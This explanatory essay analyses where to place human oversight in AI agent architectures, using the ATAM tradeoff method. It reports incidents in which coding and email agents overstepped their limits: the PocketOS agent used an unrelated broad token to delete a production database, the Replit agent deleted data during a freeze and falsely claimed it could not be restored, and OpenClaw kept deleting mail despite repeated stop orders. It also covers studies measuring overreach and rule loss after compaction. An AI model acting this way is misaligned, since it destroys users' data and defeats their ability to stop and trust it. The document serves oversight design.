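# Where to place human oversight in AI agent architectures

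## Agents, oversight and the method of architecture tradeoff analysis

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, with the result of each step shaping the next. It calls tools that read or change things outside the model, so it can edit a code repository, file an expense claim or send an email. Its mistakes therefore take effect in the world, sometimes before anyone has read its output. Oversight is a responsible person's ability to understand, limit, stop, correct and later check what an agent does.

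A designer can place human oversight at several points: when the agent receives its credentials and rules, when it plans, before each action, while it runs, or after it has finished. Oversight at any of these points takes time, adds expense or reduces the agent's autonomy (the amount of work it completes without waiting for a person), and the control it provides varies from point to point. Software engineers can analyze choices of this kind with the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the late 1990s. ATAM deals with the parts of a system and their properties, so the parts of an agent need describing first.

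### One task from request to result

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the developer's computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how it handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the page that introduces a software project.

The user's sentence comes last in the model's input. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts general instructions, a list of available tools, the current folder and a message about permissions before it. The permissions message covers which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask the user before running a command.

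The model replies with a short summary of its reasoning and a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to everything sent so far, and sends the longer text back. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. It ends when the model produces a message for the user, here a sentence reporting the new diagram, instead of another tool call. Bolin's imaginary user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history attached.

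The agent seems to remember earlier steps mostly because the harness resends the conversation each time. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so at each step the model has only the text the harness supplies. That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a process called compaction. One of those items is encrypted, so the user cannot fully read what the agent has carried forward.

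The README job needs no credentials beyond access to the model. An agent that files expenses needs a key or password for the company's system, and that system will normally accept any call the key permits, even if the user didn't intend it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count credential handling as part of the harness, along with memory stores, approval gates, monitoring and recovery procedures. They write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. These are separated because they vary independently, so someone can give a weak model broad credentials or a strong model no authority to act.

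Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly divides agents into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a potential point of oversight. A weakness in one can undo the safeguards in another. For example, Codex's sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a command can touch) covers only its built-in shell tool. Tools that the user connects must enforce their own limits, so a person who assumes that the permissions message describes every tool will be wrong about some of them.

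### Where a person can step in

For one run of an agent, the points of oversight come in this order:

1. Before the task, a person chooses the credentials, tools and rules. Anthropic's users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must wait before it sends an invitation.
2. At the planning stage, the agent presents its intended steps and the person edits or approves them before anything runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode for this.
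3. Before each action, a gate holds the tool call until a person, a fixed rule or a classifier (a model that sorts calls into safe and dangerous) allows it.
4. During the run, a person watches and can pause the agent, stop it or take over.
5. After the run, a person reads the record of what the agent did, corrects it and undoes what still can be undone.

Designers can combine these approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent harnesses, describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. In this view, designers can adjust the agent's autonomy in the harness for each task and tool, and they have to decide where to put the approval gates.

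Most of the recent literature accepts that a person cannot approve every action an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each action once chains of action grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Sources differ more on whether to monitor the agent while it works. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring defeats the autonomy for which people use agents, while loose monitoring misses failures that emerge only across many actions, so control should move to the stages before and after the run. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) keeps interruption and takeover among its practical mechanisms because the environment can otherwise change faster than a person can correct the agent. The two positions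 are closer than they look, because a stop button adds almost no burden while unused, and most of the burden comes from the attention needed to know when to press it.

Approval prompts have a similar problem with attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how often to prompt as an unresolved question, because people approve mechanically when there are too many prompts, and with too few, a prompt may arrive only after an irreversible step. People approve most of the prompts they see.

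### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what people actually do, whereas the arguments above concern what they ought to do. The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve participants used agents daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers let participants explain in their own words what oversight meant and asked about their work before, during and after an agent's run. They then labelled and grouped the answers in three rounds.

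The study identified four forms of oversight work. A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before delegating a task. One participant kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, while another left the settings at their defaults. Co-planning means working out the steps with the agent, cutting the task into small pieces, and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code by hand. Real-time monitoring means reading logs or reasoning during the run and pausing the agent if it strays. Post hoc review means reading the changed code, testing it, and sending the agent back to fix it.

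The four forms match four of the five points above: rules granted beforehand, the plan, interruption and the record. The study has no separate form for approval of each action. This may reflect the interview questions as much as the developers, and the researchers call the before-and-after structure an organising device that their questions shaped.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to look at an agent's reasoning. They talked most about later review. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small. For production software, developers mostly delegated jobs that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which left little to watch. Those who did intervene found steering unreliable. One developer reported that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

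Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and assumed the agent had followed its plan. The last shortcut looks the most dangerous for oversight, because a plan doesn't show what the agent did.

The study provides good evidence that these four forms exist but weak evidence of how common each is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets, so money hardly affected how they supervised. The finding about monitoring is also hard to apply to agents that run for hours, because there is far more to watch and an early error has more time to spread.

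### The tradeoff method

Engineers could analyse speed, reliability or security one at a time, but nobody had a principled way to trace how these properties interact in a real system. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) addresses this gap. It compares the software architect to a sound engineer setting a 28-band equalizer, whose controls affect one another, without a spectrum analyser.

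The fuller description came two years later. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, give its purpose as to "assess the consequences of architectural decisions in light of quality attribute requirements". A quality attribute is a measurable property of a system other than its function, such as latency, cost or security. The evaluation has nine steps, which take about three days of meetings, often with a break of several weeks in the middle:

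1. The evaluation team explains the method.
2. The project manager presents the business goals.
3. The architect presents the architecture.
4. The architect names the main design approaches.
5. The group builds a utility tree, a ranked outline of the qualities that the system needs.
6. The evaluators question the design approaches against the most important entries in the tree.
7. A wider group, including users and maintainers, proposes further scenarios and votes on them.
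8. The evaluators repeat the analysis with the winning scenarios as test cases.
9. The team presents its findings.

The method relies mainly on scenarios. A scenario is a short statement of one interaction with the system, and it must make clear the stimulus (what happens), the environment (under what conditions) and the response (what the system should then do, in measurable or observable terms). In one example from 2000, a remote user requests a database report at a peak period and receives it within five seconds. Kazman and colleagues reject requirements such as "modifiable and robust" because no observation could refute them.

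The utility tree ranks scenarios. Its root is the system's overall usefulness, its main branches are quality attributes, and its leaves are scenarios. Each scenario is rated high, medium or low on how much it matters to the system's success, and again on how hard the architects expect it to be. Three grades are enough because people could not reliably make finer distinctions.

From there the evaluators look for three things:

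- A risk is an important architectural decision that nobody has made yet, or one that someone has made without fully understanding its consequences.
- A sensitivity point is a parameter of the architecture with which some measurable quality attribute is highly correlated.
- A tradeoff point is a parameter that hosts more than one sensitivity point, where a change in it affects the attributes differently.

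Kazman and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a communication channel. Suppose that a system's throughput depends heavily on the throughput of one channel, and its availability depends heavily on that channel's reliability. The channel's throughput and reliability are then both sensitivity points. If a faster channel improves throughput but is less reliable, the channel's speed is a tradeoff point. Whether a sensitivity point is a risk depends on the value of the parameter, and by the end of an evaluation the team should have classified every such point as either acceptable or a risk.

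The analysis can take little mathematics, as in the method's worked example of a battlefield control system. One commander's computer served up to 25 soldiers' computers over a shared radio link of 9,600 bits per second, and the design allowed for a single backup commander. Dividing the message sizes by the link speed gave about 216 seconds for a soldier's computer to collect what it needed to become a backup. More backups would help the system survive attacks, but keeping each one up to date would use about 1% of the link, and acknowledgement messages would add to that. The number of backups was therefore a tradeoff point between availability and performance, which the contractor building the system had not realized.

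Kazman and colleagues count an ATAM evaluation as a success if it identifies trends and locates risks. The method does not predict exact values, which they say would be impossible early in a design, when too little information exists. Repairing the design is a separate job. Teaching slides by Bass, Clements and Kazman record more than a decade of use in fields from cars to finance and defence, although *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) notes that high demands on resources have limited industrial adoption. The meetings account for a large part of those demands. An analyst who works from published accounts of agents can follow the middle steps but has no stakeholders to vote, so the ratings of importance remain one person's judgment.

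### Five attributes and their measures

The participants in each ATAM evaluation choose which attributes to assess. These five are the most relevant to supervising agents, and each needs a response that someone could count or time.

| Attribute | Meaning | Measurable response |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | How reliably people can prevent, stop or reverse an agent's unwanted actions | Share of dangerous actions that a gate or a person stops or reverses |
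| Auditability | How completely and quickly people can establish afterwards what the agent did, on whose authority and why | Minutes a reviewer needs to answer those questions for one action |
| Autonomy | How much work the agent completes without waiting for a person | Share of tool calls that run without a human decision |
| Latency | How long the user waits for the result | Minutes that oversight adds to a run |
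| Cost | What a run consumes in labour and money | Minutes of human time per run, plus fees for the models |

A dangerous action can come from a misunderstanding or from a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads divert it from the user's task. A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In a run of 200 tool calls, two of them dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about ten needless interruptions, which reduce autonomy and increase latency and cost.

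Controllability depends on more than the gate. Let m be the miss rate, s the share of missed actions that a person halts in time, and r the share of the remainder that someone can reverse. The share of dangerous actions that escapes all control is then

m × (1 − s) × (1 − r).

If the gate misses 20% of harmful actions, the person watching stops 10% of those in time, and half of the rest can be reversed, then 9% of harmful actions are neither stopped nor reversed. If none can be reversed, the figure is 18%, even though the gate and the person watching perform as well as before. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues, in legal terms, that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible.

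An agent system can be made easier to audit without changing its model. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, describe Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent sends out several others to search. Users complained that it missed readily available information. The team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing, a step-by-step record of execution, to the live system.

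### A model scenario

The full scenario below adapts Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses. In the example, the company's system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and the agent pauses to ask whether it should look up the expense policy. Suppose the agent instead splits the charge in two. That would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it causes harm. The scenario's entries follow the template from 2000, with invented figures.

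| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | After a rejection, the agent resubmits a hotel charge of $180 as two claims of $90 |
| Attribute | Controllability (importance high, difficulty medium) |
| Environment | Normal operation; 30 receipts, six of them over $100; the user is busy elsewhere; the agent's credential allows it to submit claims in the user's name |
| Stimulus | The agent issues the tool call that submits the first $90 claim |
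| Response | In at least 95 of 100 such cases, a gate or a person stops the claims before the company pays, at a cost of no more than five minutes of the user's time per run |

Three architectural decisions affect the response.

| Decision | Sensitivity point for | Tradeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount above which a claim needs approval, now $100 | Controllability, cost | A lower limit catches more and takes more of the user's time | Splitting a charge evades the limit |
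| Scope of the credential: submit claims, or only draft them | Controllability, latency | Drafts are safer, but every claim waits for the user | The agent can submit claims on its own |
| Whether the log links a rejected claim to later ones | Auditability | None of note | Nobody has decided |

With the limit at $100, the user sees six prompts, which take two minutes at 20 seconds each. The design fails the scenario outright because the user never sees either half of the hotel charge. With the limit at zero, the user sees all 30 receipts and both halves. These 32 prompts take nearly 11 minutes, more than twice the allowance, and the halves may still appear as separate, harmless-looking requests.

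If the credential only permits drafts, the agent prepares the claims and the user submits them together from a list of 31 lines, with the two hotel entries for the same night side by side. At eight seconds a line, this takes about four minutes, which meets the limit on human time. The 29 legitimate claims now wait until the user returns, perhaps for hours. Reasoning about the architecture cannot settle whether users would notice the pair in 95 cases out of 100, so the designer would have to test this by planting split charges in real batches.

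## The PocketOS deletion: limits set by credentials and services

A credential that only permits drafts protects the user of an expense agent even when nobody is watching. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, had no comparable limit on its coding agent. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The deletion also erased the backups.

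### One request in nine seconds

Most of the public evidence about the agent's side comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
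2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
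5. Railway's system deleted the production volume and its backups. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports a detail consistent with the guess, which is that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

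Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer during the nine seconds. He realised something was wrong when texts arrived about systems going down. Watching more carefully would hardly have helped, because searching files and sending web requests are ordinary steps for a coding agent, and the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A stop button would have halted the agent but not a deletion that Railway's system had already accepted. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to act as a gate, reading the request before it was sent and recognising that the identifier belonged to production.

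No gate caught the call and nobody stopped it in time, so in the formula for actions that escape all control, m × (1 − s) × (1 − r), m was 1 and s was 0. The result then depended only on r, the chance of reversing the deletion, which nobody at PocketOS knew. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

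### Why the 48-hour delay did not apply

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's API (the interface through which programs control the service) handled it like a request from any script. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately and offered no way to undo the deletion.

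In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab blamed accidental deletions on tools rather than unskilled users and presented the 48-hour delay as the remedy. But Railway applied the delay only to deletions made through the dashboard. After another customer lost a database on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the API bypassed the safeguard. An agent that works through commands and web requests will usually use the API, so its deletions won't be delayed.

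The backups failed for a similar reason. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that in this case the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Only Railway's staff could reverse the deletion, and they did so after the weekend in which PocketOS's customers needed the data.

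Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a customer could limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope because the steps for creating a token made that the easiest choice. Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have been enough. These options limit where a token works, and Railway's documentation describes no way to limit a token to managing domains. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live product, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

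Crane accepted part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

### What Railway changed

A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The company delayed backup deletions too, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. It also offers agents connections through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. All of these measures support controllability, but they have different drawbacks.

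| Measure | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on every route, for volumes and their backups | Storage; data that someone wants gone stays two more days | Losses that nobody notices in time |
| Access to chosen projects only, at viewer, member or admin level | Set-up time; failed calls when the agent needs more | Anything the chosen level permits |
| Access tokens that expire after an hour | Repeated logins, or a second credential that renews the first | Misuse within the hour |
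| Marks on destructive tools, so that the user's software can ask first | Autonomy and latency | Software that ignores the marks |

Of these limits, the delay restricts the agent's autonomy least, because an agent with a legitimate reason to delete a volume can keep working without waiting for anyone. But it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its product stopped working. If the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opened over the weekend, the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday afternoon. The delay also applies only to deleting a volume. If an agent logs in to the database and empties its tables, recovery depends on backups or on restoring the database to an earlier moment, a feature Railway added for Postgres in May.

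The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file. If the token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Short-lived tokens do little to stop an agent that already holds a valid one, since the deletion took only nine seconds.

Work on token scope was still incomplete in December 2026. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists account, workspace and project tokens, and an account token can still do anything its owner can do. Railway also runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. By default, this server reuses the developer's own login. It doesn't accept project tokens, the narrowest kind, because billing and audit trails require a user's identity. A project token would limit the agent more, but a personal login shows more clearly on whose authority the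 agent acted. OAuth avoids most of this tradeoff because the user chooses which projects to share and the token still belongs to that user, though it requires a browser login.

Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway labels its destructive tools, but that falls short because the user's software decides whether to show a prompt. A version of the server that runs on the developer's machine returns a preview and then requires `confirm: true`, but the documentation does not require a person to send that reply. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the local server has a tool that removes volumes and Railway advises users to keep the server away from production where they can.

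### Replit and Amazon

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but one token gave access to both. Replit, where people build and run applications by instructing an agent, did not separate the two. In July 2025, its agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's company for software founders, with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order in capital letters, eleven times by SaaStr's count. The agent also falsely told him that he could not restore the data.

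heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* explains that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. The application was only a demo, but the data was real, and Lemkin recovered it from a backup. SaaStr admits that it never expected the preview and the live product to share a database. If an agent ordinarily works in production, an instruction to leave production alone is hard to follow or to check.

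Replit began separating the databases within days. Its agent now works on a development database, and according to Replit's documentation it cannot modify the production one. It can inspect live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. The user now reviews the changes together instead of deciding on each command, much as the expense user reviews a list of drafts.

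A person can still get that decision wrong. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing deletes the column's data. The separation also took a long time to reach every application. Under Replit's older system, a copied application could share the original's database, and Replit shut down the last of those shared databases only in June 2026.

A case at Amazon also involved an agent's credentials, though the facts are in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud division, the previous December. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervention, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool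 decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review its changes. The newspaper also reported a second outage.

Amazon denied that the second event affected AWS and called the first "user error". It said a misconfigured role had interrupted one cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and that the same could have happened with any tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

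The dispute is more about blame than architecture. In both versions, an agent or its user had more authority than the job required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person checks the use of a powerful credential. This improves controllability, but it takes a colleague's time and delays urgent repairs. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

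### How often agents exceed their authority

These incidents became public because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overreach. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach, in fields from travel to healthcare. Each task has a contract containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any listed action, even a harmless one. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible, but every task can be completed without them.

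The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, running every task once in each of the 24 configurations. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, and the agent listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside its workspace and read a private finance file.

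The comparison closest to PocketOS used 87 matched pairs of tasks. One version of each task included malicious text, with either instructions to overreach or misleading claims about the agent's authority. The other included only ordinary pressure, such as a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. A defence that only detects prompt injection would therefore miss much of the overreach, and none of the three incidents above involved an attacker.

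Overall, more reasoning did not help, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The choice of model made some difference, with average rates from 15.4% to 23.7%. Crane complained that he had paid for the best model available. A better model might have made the deletion less likely, but a credential without permission to delete would have prevented it.

The overreach rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in runs where it did not. The researchers did not assign agents to ask, so this does not show that asking caused the difference. Their simulated user also always answered and never tired of questions.

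The 19.2% is better read as the rate at which agents overreach when a task gives them a reason to and only their own judgment restrains them than as an estimate for everyday use. Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overreach, and Zhang and colleagues left out the access controls that might have stopped it. Only 44 of the 286 tasks come directly from documented cases, and the other 242 are invented variations on them. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit.

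### Written rules and enforced boundaries

PocketOS had written rules. One, which the agent quoted back to Crane, forbade destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Read literally, this rule does not cover a request to a hosting company. Better wording might have helped, but an agent can also lose its rules when the harness compacts a long history.

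Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how such rules affect agents that reach a boundary. He wrote a one-page rules file and gave it to four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. Three of them, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, were also put in situations that encouraged breaking a rule. In one, which closely resembles PocketOS, the token for the job has expired or belongs to the wrong environment, a token with broader permissions sits in a file the task does not need, and the documentation describes a destructive command as an emergency procedure. For comparison, Dhuri put a gate in front of the simulated service to block requests on a fixed list, with no model involved.

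Agents behind the gate rarely attempted forbidden requests, doing so in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, which sent seven such requests in one run, and the gate blocked every one. Without the gate, and with only a neutral file that contained no relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

This is weaker evidence against rules files than the title suggests. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was active at these boundaries in every run with the rules file, so the results don't show how many crossings the file would have prevented alone. One result favours the file. In the PocketOS-like test, OpenCode found a broader token and used it in all five runs without the file, but with the file it tried to use such a token once, and the gate stopped it. The gate's perfect score is also partly a result of the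 test's design, since Dhuri knew each forbidden request in advance and wrote the list to match, while real teams have to guess which requests to forbid.

The file also made one agent perform worse. One of its instructions was to require a key on any request that might arrive twice, so that the request takes effect only once. Another was to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required keys in parts of the program where the task had not asked for them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The effect of an instruction can therefore depend on the agent, whereas a gate blocks a listed request whichever agent sends it.

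### The cost of narrow access

A developer could object that narrow credentials and separate environments take constant maintenance and get in the way of useful work. There is good evidence that they are hard to maintain. PocketOS ended up with a broad token because that was the easiest kind to create. Amazon misconfigured a role after two decades of running cloud services. Dhuri, while studying this problem, accidentally left the keys of four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four. Separating environments can also disrupt applications. Publishing a database change on Replit can briefly take an application offline, and Replit's documentation includes repair instructions for applications that stopped working or lost access to their data when the shared databases closed.

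How much useful work the restriction blocks depends on how often the agent needs the forbidden operation. Suppose a company deletes a production volume once a month, and each deletion takes a person ten minutes because the agent's credential doesn't allow it. That adds up to two hours of work a year. In a reply to a critic quoted by PC Gamer, Crane said he was up for two days straight after the incident, or about 48 hours. Counting only his time, the restriction saves as many hours as it takes if it prevents one such incident in 24 years.

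Suppose the restricted operation is a routine database change that the company makes once on each of 250 working days a year. At ten minutes per change, the restriction takes nearly 42 hours a year, and to be worthwhile it has to prevent an incident about every 14 months. Many teams would reasonably decide against it. For frequent operations, a delay or a tested backup is usually better because it takes almost no human time until something goes wrong. The frequency of an operation is therefore a sensitivity point for the time spent on restricting it, and the objection is strong for everyday changes but weak for deleting production storage.

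Some services now avoid the need to write separate permissions for every agent, which is part of the maintenance burden. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit on privileges that an administrator can set once for a whole account on its data platform. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so employees keep their normal access when they work by hand, and it never gives an agent more access than the user already has. But the service has to recognise that an agent is acting. Railway's API received an ordinary web request with a valid token and treated it like a request from any other script.

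## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: approval rules kept in the agent's memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, work on her email. The agent ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. She relied on a written rule to restrain it, as PocketOS had.

Yue asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting mail. Willison (2026) reproduced the exchange Yue posted on 23 February. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February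 that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the whole inbox.

Yue thinks the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The keep list fits this explanation, since the agent still had the sorting task and had lost only the order to wait. But she also told a commenter that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. Confirming her explanation would require the summary the agent was working from.

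The design had two faults. First, Yue's approval rule existed only as text in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model blocked the delete command, which made unapproved deletions more likely. Second, her attempts to stop the agent went through the same conversation, as more text for the model to interpret, which made it less likely that a deletion would be halted in time. Fixing either fault would have limited the damage.

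### How compaction loses a rule

Models measure text in tokens, which are fragments of words and unrelated to API tokens. VelvetShark, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, explains in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* what OpenClaw does as the context window fills.

1. The harness estimates the length of the history. With a window of 200,000 tokens and the settings VelvetShark recommends, it acts at 156,000.
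2. It sends the model a prompt that the user does not see, with an instruction to save anything important to files.
3. A model reads the older part of the conversation and writes a summary. Roughly the last 20,000 tokens stay word for word.
4. For the next call, the harness combines the agent's standing files, which it reads from disk, with the summary and the recent messages.
5. The agent carries on from there. The full transcript stays on disk, where a person can read it, but the model no longer receives it.

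Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the mail, so when the window filled, the instruction was in the part that the model summarises. Step 2 might have saved it, but that step saves only what the model selects as important. A large batch of mail can also push the history past the limit all at once. The model provider then rejects the request, and OpenClaw compacts immediately without saving anything first. A small inbox never fills the window, so weeks of testing would not have triggered the compaction that Yue blames.

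*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated her situation in an experiment. The researchers gave an agent a mailbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then wrote "Continue" or something similar without approving any deletions. The researchers produced 20 compacted histories and continued each one with five different phrases.

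The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 25 of the 100, the summary had kept the rule, and the agent deleted mail in two. In the other 75, the rule was missing from the summary, and the agent deleted mail in 28. Each summary was used in five sessions, so the 100 sessions are not fully independent observations.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the figure to 13 in 100. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A rule in the context window makes a violation less likely, but the tool still runs whenever the model calls it.

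Wang and colleagues also placed 15 rules in long histories of chat, tool use and research, and tested several compaction methods. On average, the compacted text kept 17% of the rules. Calling a rule important, or saying that it applied to the whole session, helped somewhat, but no wording they tried made a rule likely to be kept.

A summariser can drop rules even when told to keep them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a summary prompt that asks for constraints that should persist. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, and the first summary still omitted about one of the three on average. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the rules.

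### Seven models and a missing rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or a purchase limit of $100. The agent then did some harmless work before receiving a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the resulting tool call, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, with 1,323 episodes across all conditions.

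While the full rule was in the context, no model broke it. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the rate was 47%, so compaction removed much but not all of the rule's effect. After compaction, the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as the ban on outside email, but by only six for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that violate such norms even without a rule. Yue's instruction was closer to a company-specific rule, because deleting old newsletters is an ordinary and helpful task for an email assistant.

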